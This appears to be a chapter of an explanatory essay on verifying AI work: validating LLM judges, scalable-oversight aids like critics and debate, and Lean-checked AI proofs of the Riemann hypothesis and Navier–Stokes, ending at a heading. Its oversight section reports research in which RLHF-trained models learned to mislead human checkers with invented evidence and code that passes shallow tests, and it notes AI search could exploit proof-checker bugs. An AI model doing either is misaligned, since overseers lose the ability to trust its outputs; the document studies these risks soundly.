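An expert cell biologist checked the judge in BIABench by marking 20 of the runs without seeing its verdicts. The two agreed on 87 per cent of the 922 items that both decided, with a kappa of 0.67. On the items the marking scheme rates as critical, such as measuring the original image rather than an enhanced copy, agreement rose to 97 per cent, but kappa fell to 0.52.

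Pan and colleagues' figures imply the following counts for the critical items.

| 221 critical items | Judge passed | Judge failed |
|---|---|---|
| Expert passed | 210 | 3 |
| Expert failed | 4 | 4 |

The 97 per cent agreement comes almost entirely from the 210 items that both the judge and the expert passed. A judge that passed every item would have caught no failures and still agreed with the expert on 213 of the 221 items, or 96 per cent. Because both passed so many items, chance alone would produce 93.4 per cent agreement. The judge's 96.8 per cent is about halfway from there to perfect agreement, so kappa is about 0.5.

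If half the items were faulty, and the same judge still caught half of the faults and rejected 1.4 per cent of the sound items, it would agree with the expert only 74 per cent of the time. Kappa would barely change, at 0.49. The share of failures the judge caught, four out of eight, is a better measure than either figure of whether it protects against critical errors. However, eight failures are too few to estimate that share well, and the true rate could be anywhere from 16 to 84 per cent.

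These comparisons also leave out every item that the judge marked "unknown". The expert could decide 163 of those and marked 41 per cent of them as failed, compared with 27 per cent of the items that both decided. The judge was therefore more likely to abstain on items that the expert failed.

In the extreme case described by Jarmak (2026) in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, two graders that pass everything agree 100 per cent of the time, but kappa is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. Jarmak also shows how to avoid the problem when choosing outputs for a validation test. If 950 of every 1,000 outputs are routine, 30 are borderline and 20 are defective, a random sample of 100 would contain about two defective ones, and missing one would halve the measured detection rate. The tester should instead collect about 40 of each kind and weight the results to match the real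 mix. If the judge catches 36 of 40 defective outputs, its true detection rate is probably between 76 and 97 per cent.

A judge that agreed perfectly with the expert could still give high marks to incorrect analyses, because the marking scheme measures whether the agent worked professionally. Five of the 20 runs scored below 0.1 out of 1 when the program compared their results with the published ones, yet the expert gave them 0.74 to 0.82 for how they had worked. Across all 20 runs, the expert's marks were unrelated to the accuracy of the results.

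### Testing whether a model can replace an expert

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) proposes a two-stage check for AI judges. In the first stage, two or more experts independently apply the same written standard to the same outputs. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, should be at least 0.67. If it is lower, the experts revise the standard, because a model can't reproduce a verdict that the experts don't share. In the second stage, the model judges outputs that nobody used to develop it, and the tester compares its verdicts with the experts' settled ones. The paper requires an F1 score above 0.70. F1 combines the share of the judge's positive verdicts that are right with the share of true cases that it finds, and a perfect score is 1.

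The researchers tried this on AI answers to questions about the news, with two experts and a senior expert to settle disputes.

| Standard | Agreement between experts (alpha) | Judge's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of source cited | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Source is state-controlled | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Answer is politically neutral | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Direction of political lean | 0.65 | 0.79 |

The standard for political lean fails the first stage. Two others pass narrowly, and their true alpha could be below 0.67 given sampling error. The second threshold is also easier to meet than it seems, because the F1 scores in the table are averages weighted by how common each verdict is. If 5 per cent of sources were state-controlled, a judge that never flagged one would score about 0.93. This judge's unweighted average, which counts the rare verdict as much as the common one, is 0.95, so it did much better than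 a judge that never flagged a source.

The judge did less well on whole answers. When the researchers combined its verdicts into an overall mark for each answer's sources, the marks correlated with the experts' at only 0.37. Two AI coding agents that wrote their own standards did worse, at 0.14 and 0.16, but they had never seen the experts' labels, while the expert-guided judge had been repeatedly corrected against such labels. The comparison therefore shows that expert input helps, but not how much of the gain came from the standards and how much from the labels. Most of the researchers work for Forum AI, the company that builds these judges, so an outside replication would be valuable.

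Some fields would never pass the first stage. Nagl and colleagues cite a study in which 23 graders marked the same 15 beginners' law exams on a scale from 0 to 18, where 4 is a pass. The highest and lowest grades for the same answer were 6.5 points apart on average. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a test for such cases, based on whether the model's judgments match the experts' as closely as another expert's would.

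The tester needs at least three experts who have marked the same kind of output. She sets one expert aside and, for each output, checks whether the model's mark or that expert's is closer to the marks of the others. A tie counts for both. Suppose the model is at least as close as the expert on 80 per cent of outputs, and the expert is at least as close as the model on 85 per cent. Because the model is much cheaper, it may score lower than the expert by a set allowance. For skilled judges the allowance is 15 points, so to win against this expert the model must score above 70 per cent, by a margin too large to be chance. The tester repeats this for every expert, and the model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

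Nagl and colleagues applied the test to 45 solutions to law exams. Three of a pool of five reviewers marked each solution without knowing who or what had written it. On average, the judge's mark differed from the mean of the three by 10.8 points out of 100, and the reviewers' highest and lowest marks for the same solution were 23.9 points apart. If the reviewers' marks are normally distributed, a fourth reviewer would have differed from the mean by about 13 points on average, slightly more than the judge did.

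On solutions written by people, with or without AI help, the main judge won against three of the five reviewers and passed the test. Claude Opus 4.7 also passed, while four other models failed. On solutions written by AI, which the benchmark's ranking depends on, the main judge won against none of the five. Neither result is secure, because each reviewer had marked between 7 and 21 solutions and Calderon and colleagues recommend 50 to 100. Nagl and colleagues concede that the judge's true winning rate on the human solutions could be anywhere from 15 to 95 per cent, and call the pass a promising direction.

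A pass also means less when the experts disagree on principle. Suppose three psychiatrists always score a chatbot's disclaimers 2, 3 and 4 respectively, because they have different views of good care. A model that gives every response a 3 without reading it would tie or win every comparison. The tester should therefore include some outputs with known faults, which a model has to read to mark correctly.

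### When people can't readily check the output

All these tests compare the model with people, so they assume that people can tell good work from bad. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) shows how that assumption can fail. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people are likely to approve of. The researchers gave people three to ten minutes to check a model's answers to questions about a long text or to programming problems.

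Training made the model better at convincing the checkers but no better at the tasks. The checkers accepted wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points on the questions and 18 on the programs. Although nobody had trained the model to deceive, it had learned to select or invent supporting evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests a hurried checker would try. If judges regularly miss a certain kind of error, they approve outputs that contain it, and training makes those outputs more common. The models in this experiment are now old and the checkers had little time, so the size of the effect may be different in other settings. But the same mechanism would apply just as well to a lenient model judge.

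An AI critic can help a human judge by pointing out possible faults. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues found that people with this help noticed about 50 per cent more flaws in summaries. Critics also report faults that don't exist. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues found that people working with a critic caught about as many bugs in code as the critic did alone, and reported fewer bugs that didn't exist.

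In a debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Each model is meant to expose the other's false claims, including ones the judge would have missed. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested this with questions about stories the judges could not read. The judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 per cent without help. This set-up suits debate unusually well because the debaters could quote from the story and a program checked that the quotations were real.

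In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate in a harder setting, where people judged claims about COVID-19 and climate change on which many already had firm views. Debate made them 4 to 10 percentage points more accurate than talking to a single AI adviser did. On COVID-19, people with mainstream beliefs gained up to 15 points, while sceptics, whose own beliefs made accurate judgment harder, gained about 5.

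Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, found no overall benefit from the simple forms of help they tested. Their participants knew that the AI system was usually right but sometimes wrong. Arguments for both answers did help people when the system was wrong. In a second experiment, people who researched the question online became more confident in the system's answer even when it was wrong. They also reanalysed earlier, more hopeful results and concluded that these were probably due in part to people knowing things the models did not, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

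Recchia and colleagues argue that aided judges should have to do better than someone who accepts every answer the system gives. If a system is right on 90 of 100 questions, someone who accepts every answer will be 90 per cent accurate. Someone who catches 5 of the 10 errors but rejects 8 correct answers will be only 87 per cent accurate, yet more useful if missed errors do serious harm. Experiments on aids to judging should therefore report separately how many errors judges catch and how many correct answers they reject.

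How an assistant presents its help also matters. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, gave people an AI assistant for checking facts. People relied on it too much when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence, but were better at knowing when to trust it when it showed only the search results and evidence it had found. For the German contract, an assistant could show the German clause, the English clause and the relevant statute side by side, and let the lawyer record her verdict before it offers one. The company can check whether this helps by planting errors in some clauses and comparing how many she finds with and without the assistant.

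## Checking a mathematical proof produced with AI

The lawyer who checks the German contract has to judge each clause herself, however good her AI assistant is. A mathematician can leave most of the equivalent work to a proof checker if someone has written the proof in a formal language such as Lean. The checker verifies each step regardless of how convincing the argument seems or whether a famous mathematician or an AI model wrote it.

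### What a proof checker leaves to people

In Lean, a small piece of code called the kernel checks proofs, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. Everything else, including any AI model, only proposes proofs for the kernel to accept or reject. If the kernel works properly and accepts a proof, the theorem follows from Lean's axioms, which are statements assumed without proof. Few mathematicians would object to the three standard axioms, which are, roughly, that statements which imply each other are equal, that equivalent objects can be merged into one, and that an element can be chosen from any nonempty collection.

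An author can add other axioms, however. Someone who added the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom could then "prove" it in one line. An author can also leave a gap and mark it with the word `sorry`, which Lean accepts with a warning. Both are easy to detect, because Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, and a gap appears in that list as an extra axiom.

It is harder to tell whether the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean. The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, which takes a complex number s (a number with a real and an imaginary part) and returns another. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that at all its other zeros, the real part of s is 1/2. According to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, the positions of these zeros determine how far the number of primes below a given limit differs from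 the standard estimate.

The simplest definition of the zeta function is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, which converges only where the real part of s is greater than 1. A careless author could define the function only in that region, where it has no zeros, and then give a valid but worthless proof that all its zeros have real part 1/2.

Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics for Lean, contains a better statement: if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor one of the numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. The exception for 1 makes no difference. The zeta function has no finite value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns a nonzero value there.

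A reader might also doubt that Mathlib's zeta function is the standard one. A programmer added the statement years before anyone had a proof, "just for fun" according to the record of the change, *feat (number_theory/zeta_function): relate to Dirichlet series*. The same change included proofs that the function is differentiable everywhere except at 1 and equals the familiar sum where the real part of s is greater than 1. Only one function has both properties away from 1, so Mathlib's function is the right one. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the wider project.

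A formal statement doesn't always match the problem it is meant to express. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved part of the Yang–Mills problem, which asks for a rigorous foundation for the equations physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that OpenAI convened five outside physicists to check that the Lean code corresponded to the problem. They said they were satisfied that it did, but did not claim to fully understand the model's 1,147-page written proof.

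In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Woit objects that the official description of the problem excludes this sort of existence proof. He says the model showed only that a limit exists, while the description also requires a proof that the limit has certain properties. If he has described the proof correctly, OpenAI claimed too much in its announcement, even if the Lean code has no errors. No proof checker can settle this dispute, because it is about how to read the official description, which is in English.

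Finally, people have to check the proof checker itself. Lean has had bugs, but programmers have written versions of its kernel in several languages, and Hindustan Times points out that a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another. Lean's release notes describe fixes for several soundness bugs, which could let the kernel accept an invalid proof. Some of these bugs could also let an invalid proof past comparator, a tool that checks whether a proof proves the intended statement, unless the user also ran an outside checker. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat's Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* (2026), a brief news digest, says that one bug in the summer of 2026 let through a false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, another famous open problem.

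Bugs in a proof checker's kernel matter more when an AI system writes the proof. People rarely stumble on such a bug, but a system that tries millions of variations of a proof until one passes may find it even if nobody intended to cheat.

### How people checked the Riemann hypothesis proof

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced in a four-page note on his website that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. He linked to a library of Lean code rather than publishing a conventional paper. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) gives the library's size as 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. At ten seconds per line, reading it would take about 24 years of full-time work. Some news reports mention a written version of more than 250,000 pages, but Alpöge has apologised for a joke about that figure, according to International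 Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

The work had begun in earnest only on 6 October. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov's argument uses a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge replaced this technique with a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, quotes Alpöge as saying that the chain has about √X links for a sum over the primes up to X.

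In a joint statement a day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities declared the proof correct. The Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO), which develops the language, and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports the library, endorsed the statement. IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reprints it in full. The joint statement applies four criteria from a 12 November post on the Xena Project, a blog about Lean: the formal statement is correct, the library compiles, the code proves that statement, and the proof is valid. The post appeared eight days before the proof, so nobody can have written the criteria to suit it.

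Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a detailed log of his own checks. The table combines the two accounts as they stood on 22 November.

| Check | Who reported it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compile the whole library | Sutherland and dozens of others | No errors, and everyone obtained the same export file |
| Compare the theorem with Mathlib's statement | Lean and Mathlib communities, using comparator and con-leche | Exact match |
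| List the axioms behind the five main theorems | Sutherland | Only Lean's three standard axioms |
| Check the proof with nanoda, a kernel written in the language Rust | Sutherland | Accepted in about 28 minutes |
| Check it with con-leche | Sutherland; Lean and Mathlib communities | Accepted, in just over 3 minutes in Sutherland's run |
| Check it with lean4lean | Sutherland | Accepted all 175,187 modules |
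| Check it with con-ron | Lean and Mathlib communities | Accepted |
| Check the full export with Lean's official kernel | Lean and Mathlib communities; Sutherland | Accepted, according to the joint statement; still running, according to Sutherland's log |

Compiling the code is the weakest of these checks because Lean files can run programs while they compile, and a malicious file could interfere with the kernel. The communities therefore exported the proof to a file that contains only logical steps and can't run anything, and gave that file to the checkers. For the comparison, someone wrote a new file that contained Mathlib's statement and imported nothing from Alpöge's library, so he could not have quietly redefined the zeta function.

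Running several checkers protects against a bug in one of them, but not against a flaw in Lean's logic, which they all share. The joint statement also addresses that risk. Con-leche and con-ron each come with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem, provided that set theory, on which most of mathematics rests, is sound.

The joint statement of 21 November lists the official kernel among the checkers that had passed the export, but *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that Sutherland's log still showed that check running on 22 November. Somebody else may have finished it first, or the statement may have been premature. The discrepancy matters little, because unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that the official kernel had already rechecked all the modules in another of Sutherland's tests, and the other checkers had finished. Five modules initially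 hit a computing limit in lean4lean but passed once Sutherland raised it, so this was not a logical fault.

A formally checked proof can still fail to solve the problem if the formal statement is wrong, because every checker takes that statement as given. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* overlooks this when it concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs at once. But Mathlib's statement is short, old and much studied, so it is one of the parts of the result least likely to be wrong. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, put the probability that the proof was correct at 98 or 99 per cent before the checks were complete, and it should be higher now.

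The joint statement certifies the classical Riemann hypothesis. Sutherland's five theorems also include a generalised version, which makes the same claim about related functions called Dirichlet L-functions. This version doesn't cover every function to which mathematicians have extended the hypothesis, so "Claude proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis" needs that qualification.

Anthropic floated on the stock market in the same week, so it had an obvious interest in good news. But anyone with a large enough computer, including people who distrust the company, could download the files and repeat the checks, so there was less reason to wait for independent experts than with a conventional announcement.

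Alpöge expects a massive simplification of the proof, "likely immediately". A shorter proof would have to pass the same checks again, although the comparison with Mathlib would be no harder, since the target statement would stay the same. The shorter proof would be valuable because people could read it, but it would hardly make the theorem more certain.

### Masullo's conventional draft

A few hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof on his blog and asked others to check the argument. Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, had worked on the proof without AI for almost 12 years, and it would cover an even broader family of functions. Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok* reports that Brian Conrad, Masullo's former doctoral adviser at Stanford, had been reading the draft and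 commenting on it for months. They had planned to work on it for about another year before more specialists read it.

Only people can judge this draft as it stands, and few are qualified, because they need to know the relevant number theory well enough to notice a missing step behind a plausible sentence. Conrad has the expertise, and he called the proof credible and without major gaps, according to Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, which reprints a press report. But he helped develop the proof, so his opinion can't replace an independent reading. Vakil took no position on whether the strategy works.

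About eight hours after posting the draft, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had noticed with the help of various AI models. He gave no details. The draft also has a gap that a non-expert can find. On page 522, Masullo left himself a note to state and prove the main theorems about where the zeros lie. This is plainly a major gap in the text, though Conrad may have meant that the strategy has none.

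Masullo himself said the paper was "in no way" fit for submission. As of late November, mathematicians were still reading it, and nobody had shown that it proves the hypothesis or that its approach must fail. In December, International Business Times made the draft sound more finished than it was by writing that a human-written study claiming to prove the hypothesis had also emerged.

Nobody can say how long a full review would take. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was only 129 pages long, and he needed a year to repair a gap that reviewers had found. Formalisation could speed up the review. Mereja reports that Claude put the whole proof of Fermat's theorem into Lean in 11 days, but Wiles had already supplied a complete argument. A formalisation of Masullo's draft would stop at the theorems he hasn't proved yet, unless another person or a system proved them, in which case the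 result would no longer be entirely his.

### What the Clay Mathematics Institute requires

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution to each of seven Millennium Prize Problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. Under its *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* (2018), the institute accepts no direct submissions and won't consider a solution until a qualifying outlet has published it, at least two years have passed since publication, and mathematicians around the world generally accept it. These conditions take much longer to meet than those in the joint statement.

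Under the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules*, a qualifying outlet is normally a refereed mathematics publication of worldwide repute. It must have a named editorial board, an editor who knows the field well enough to find suitable referees, and a published refereeing process through which experts verify each paper. The institute can relax these requirements if experts it chooses advise that a published solution is probably correct.

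To decide whether mathematicians accept a solution, the institute may look at articles, books and conferences that discuss it and awards that recognise it. If the institute then decides that the solution deserves detailed study, it appoints a committee of at least three people, including at least two experts in the area of the problem. The committee reports to the institute, which makes the final decision. The institute gives no reasons to the people whose work it has evaluated, and normally keeps its deliberations secret for 50 years.

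By December 2026, no academic journal had published a complete, readable account of Alpöge's proof. Unless the institute relaxes its rules on where a proof must be published, its two-year waiting period hasn't begun. If a journal published the proof in January 2027, the institute could consider it in January 2029 at the earliest.

The institute's president, Martin Bridson, called the announcement one "of historic significance" but told BBC News that the institute had not decided whether to award the prize. He said the rules date from "a pre-AI era". International Business Times reports that any award will come only after formal verification is complete. This is odd because the written rules don't mention formal verification and, according to the joint statement, it had already succeeded. The institute may want its own check, or Bridson may have meant the rest of its procedure.

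### Why "correct" and "accepted" are separate criteria

A proof is correct if its steps lead from the axioms to the theorem. It is accepted if mathematicians believe it and are willing to build on it. A proof can be one without the other. Mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map until Percy Heawood found the mistake 11 years later. Publication doesn't guarantee acceptance. In 2021 a refereed journal published Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, a statement about whole numbers, but many number theorists still reject the proof.

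The two criteria, correctness and acceptance, also serve different purposes. Many published theorems begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", and a mathematician who wants to drop the "if" needs the hypothesis to be correct. A prize committee also has reason to care about acceptance. Before proof checkers, broad acceptance after years of scrutiny was the best available evidence that a long proof was correct, and the two-year wait gave readers time to find errors.

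During the wait, readers of Alpöge's proof are very unlikely to find a faulty step that all the checkers missed. They could still find a problem in the checkers, and they will have time to work out what is new in the argument. The institute made a similar distinction about OpenAI's Navier–Stokes claim in September, when it called that problem "apparently" settled but promised a "deliberately unhurried" review.

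By December 2026, the proof had been formally verified, but the institute had not recognised it. Its website still marked the problem "Unsolved" on 22 November. Formal verification and recognition by the institute are separate criteria, so the label is not evidence against the proof, and the Lean check does not prove that the prize is due.

### Does a proof that nobody understands solve the problem?

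Maynard said he was "super excited" about the result but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that it came from AI, and noted that no human yet fully understands it. Alpöge acknowledged that he was presenting a complete argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics" (Mint, 2026).

The case for calling the problem solved is that Riemann's conjecture is either true or false, and mathematicians now know that it is true. The formal statement doesn't require anyone to understand why. A human reader would not have been a stricter judge than the computer, which Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University who has led a large Lean project, called "way pickier than I am".

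A slide presentation from Lean (2026) recounts that the mathematician Peter Scholze still had "small lingering doubts" about one of his own proofs. A team led by Johan Commelin verified the proof in Lean and simplified it, without fully understanding it. Nobody concluded that the theorem was still open. This precedent is only partly comparable to Alpöge's proof, because Scholze had devised his own proof and could explain its ideas, while the decisive steps in Alpöge's came from Claude.

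The best counterargument is that mathematicians learned little from the answer itself, since most of them already believed the Riemann hypothesis. Terence Tao told an interviewer in March 2026 that mathematicians prize such problems partly because a solution will probably need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Hector Pasten, a number theorist in Chile, told Scientific American that a proof both correct and understood would complete a dictionary between branches of mathematics, "something like a Rosetta Stone". Alpöge's 17 million lines may well contain such a connection, but nobody can use it until someone has read them.

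Conrad goes further and calls it "frankly completely outrageous" that Alpöge released a proof he did not fully understand. An author normally takes responsibility for every step, and readers rely on being able to ask about it, but here they can ask the checkers about correctness. Waiting until he understood the proof would also have kept it from the people best placed to explain it, such as the mathematician Michael Rubinstein, who released a draft explanation within two days. Conrad's objection is stronger when applied to how Alpöge's announcement prompted Masullo and his supporters to publish an unfinished manuscript, although the decision was theirs.

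It seems right to say that Alpöge and Claude solved the problem of whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. Explaining why it is true is a separate task, which nobody had finished as of December 2026. Anyone announcing such a result should say which of the two has been done, since most people who hear that a famous problem has been solved will assume both.

A proof checker can't certify that people understand a proof, so understanding needs its own criterion. One reasonable test is whether a mathematician who did not work on the proof can explain the main idea to colleagues without the software, say what would go wrong if a key step were left out, and use the method on a new problem. Alpöge expects the method to extend to a still more general form of the hypothesis, so attempting that extension would be a good test.

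A written explanation also has to match the formal proof. Its author can link each claim to the corresponding theorem in the Lean library, so readers can see where the text departs from what the checkers accepted. These links are especially important if an AI model writes the explanation, since the explanation can be fluent and wrong even when the code is right. Alpöge based his description of Claude's steps on a machine-written summary and warned in a footnote that it "might make zero sense".

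## Deciding whether a research result is new and whose it is

A claim that an AI system has made a discovery is justified only if the result is right, it is new, and the system did the part it gets credit for. If the result is a theorem, a proof checker can establish that it is true, but not that it is new or that the ideas came from the system rather than the people running it.

Specialists can judge correctness if they have the whole argument, or the data and code behind it. Novelty is harder to judge because nobody can prove that an earlier solution doesn't exist. At most, judges can say that they had found none by a certain date. The best judges are people who have worked on the same problem, since they know what other names it goes by and who has unpublished drafts on it. They need an exact statement of the result and a list of the places already searched.

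Even the best specialist can't tell from a result alone what the system contributed. She needs the prompts (including those that failed), the logs, any drafts that people gave the system, and a list of everything it could read, published or not. The developer usually holds these records and also gains the most from a generous verdict.

Sometimes the circumstances partly make up for missing records. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes a result on the Riemann hypothesis that Anthropic reported in August 2026, before the full proof. A staff member with no mathematical training asked an unreleased Claude model to "take a real stab" at the problem and left every mathematical choice to it. The model raised the share of the relevant zeros known to lie on Riemann's line from about 42 to more than 66 per cent. Mathematicians later condensed the argument. The account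 is Anthropic's own, but if it is accurate, the person who wrote the prompt can't have supplied the ideas.

### The Erdős problems that GPT-5 had not solved

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. The problems came from a website run by Thomas Bloom, who later chose the conjectures for FrontierMath Erdős. Bloom called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted it. On Bloom's site, "open" meant only that he personally knew of no solution, and GPT-5 had found published solutions he had not known about.

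The solutions were correct, and the claim was wrong only in calling them new. GPT-5 had still done something useful by finding them, because a paper may answer a question without mentioning Erdős or using his terms, and Bloom, who knows these problems as well as anyone, had missed these papers. But finding an existing solution is a different contribution from inventing one. Weil had assumed that a problem listed as open in Bloom's database had never been solved.

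Terence Tao has since kept a public list of AI contributions to Erdős problems. It has separate categories for solutions with no known earlier work, solutions where a later search found a comparable result, literature searches, and formalisations of known proofs. Placement in the first category is provisional, because someone may still find earlier work. In January 2026, for example, GPT-5.2 Pro produced a proof for problem 281, and a reader then noticed that the result followed from two much older theorems. The model had apparently found its own argument, so it deserves credit for a proof but not for settling an open question.

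### Two accounts of the Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. With the viscosity set to 1, the main equation is

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u − Δu + ∇p = f,

where u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure and f an outside force. The Millennium Prize problem asks whether a flow that starts smoothly can "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite in a finite time. The official description has four versions. A and B say that a flow with no outside force always stays smooth, and C and D say that a flow with a smooth outside force can break down.

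OpenAI claims to have proved C and D, which allow a force f. The hard part is to find an incompressible flow that blows up while f stays smooth. Anyone can pick an incompressible flow that blows up and calculate the force that would produce it, but that force would normally become infinite too.

According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company heard a rumour on 1 September that two Millennium problems had been solved, and set a new internal model to work on all the open ones. Some groups of agents got versions A and B of the Navier–Stokes problem, and others got C and D. About 100 agents first solved a related problem by showing that the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, can blow up with no outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler result and used its Codex software to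 pass useful ideas between groups. On 5 September, after 88 hours, a group of about 10,000 agents had a proof. Formalising it in Lean took another 17 hours.

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who later announced the Riemann proof, had spent about a year on similar problems. They worked as private individuals and used Claude and Codex. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that they built on a method by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had proved blowup with rough forces. By 22 August the pair had a Lean-checked proof that the Euler equations can blow up with a smooth force, but they had not solved Navier–Stokes. They published just before midnight on 7 September, about twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, because they had learned that OpenAI had heard of their progress.

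Buckmaster says he told a mathematician at OpenAI in writing on 3 September that he and Alpöge would soon post work in this area, and that OpenAI told him about its own proof on 6 September. He says he first heard that the model had simply received the problem statement, but learned during the call that a whole team had tried several approaches. He also asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on the pair's Codex sessions, which contained all their drafts, and says he got no answer.

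NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports Buckmaster's claim that OpenAI offered to make him an author of its paper if he dropped Alpöge, who works for a competitor. Live Science's *'Predatory behavior': Elite mathematicians clash over OpenAI's 'solution' to million-dollar math problem* reports that the two also allege an OpenAI representative threatened them to keep them from going public. Infobae reports that OpenAI denies Buckmaster's account of the pressure.

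### What is established and what is only alleged

OpenAI says that a rumour about Buckmaster and Alpöge prompted its effort, and it accepts that they were first with the forced Euler result. It also says that people directed the agents by choosing the problems, moving resources and deciding which ideas to share. It would therefore be misleading to say that the model was given a problem and solved it alone, although neither account shows that people supplied the decisive mathematics. The European Mathematical Society (2026) notes that OpenAI acknowledges in its paper that mathematicians and AI models worked together.

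Nobody has established that OpenAI or its agents used the pair's unpublished work. On 7 September Buckmaster wrote that he didn't know whether OpenAI had used their data and that he wasn't accusing anyone. By 22 September he had told NPR that there was "so much circumstantial evidence" that OpenAI had known more than it let on, and that "they" could mean the agents. The Week's *Proof* (2026), a press round-up from 13 October, quotes a newspaper column in which the pair say that the proof "ripped off" their work. None of these statements cites a log or document that would prove that OpenAI or its agents used the work.

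OpenAI's denial has also become stronger. In its announcement, the company said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before publication. It said it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, but thought this unlikely. Later in September, Gusev and Bernal Neira reported that OpenAI had told of an investigation ruling out any influence from Buckmaster's Codex prompts. An outsider would need OpenAI's training records to check either statement.

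Buckmaster was suspicious because almost nobody else was trying to reach the prize problem through a smooth force. But the agents could have found that route without a leak. It is in the official description, and OpenAI says it tried all four versions. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers were also public, and the agents could read a stored copy of the internet. The rumour did still give OpenAI a valuable hint, before it spent several million dollars on computing, that such problems were within reach.

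The published proofs are better evidence than the suspicions. Tao (2026) describes Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's method, which Buckmaster and Alpöge extended, as adding ever finer waves to a flow. The large-scale flow amplifies the waves, but they barely affect it. In OpenAI's proof, the effect of the small scales on the large-scale flow is essential. Lei and Ren (2026), in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II*, explain that the proof starts from a collapsing vortex that would need an infinite force in a ring-shaped region around its axis. Small, rapid pulses then supply the needed force through their average effect on the vortex. Each round of corrections leaves a smaller error, until the remaining force is smooth.

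This difference supports OpenAI's statement that the proofs "differ significantly", and makes it unlikely that the agents copied the pair's argument. The agents could still have received a smaller hint, such as which version to concentrate on.

The difference also qualifies Quanta's report, written on the day of the announcement, that both teams relied heavily on the work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. The European Mathematical Society calls OpenAI's strategy "closely related" to theirs. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa seem to deserve credit for showing that a forced blowup was a promising target, but less for the details of OpenAI's construction. Infobae points out that the announcement doesn't mention them, though OpenAI's paper cites them. The Clay Mathematics Institute's rules allow a prize citation to recognise earlier published work if a solution crucially depends on it.

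### How far people have checked the proof

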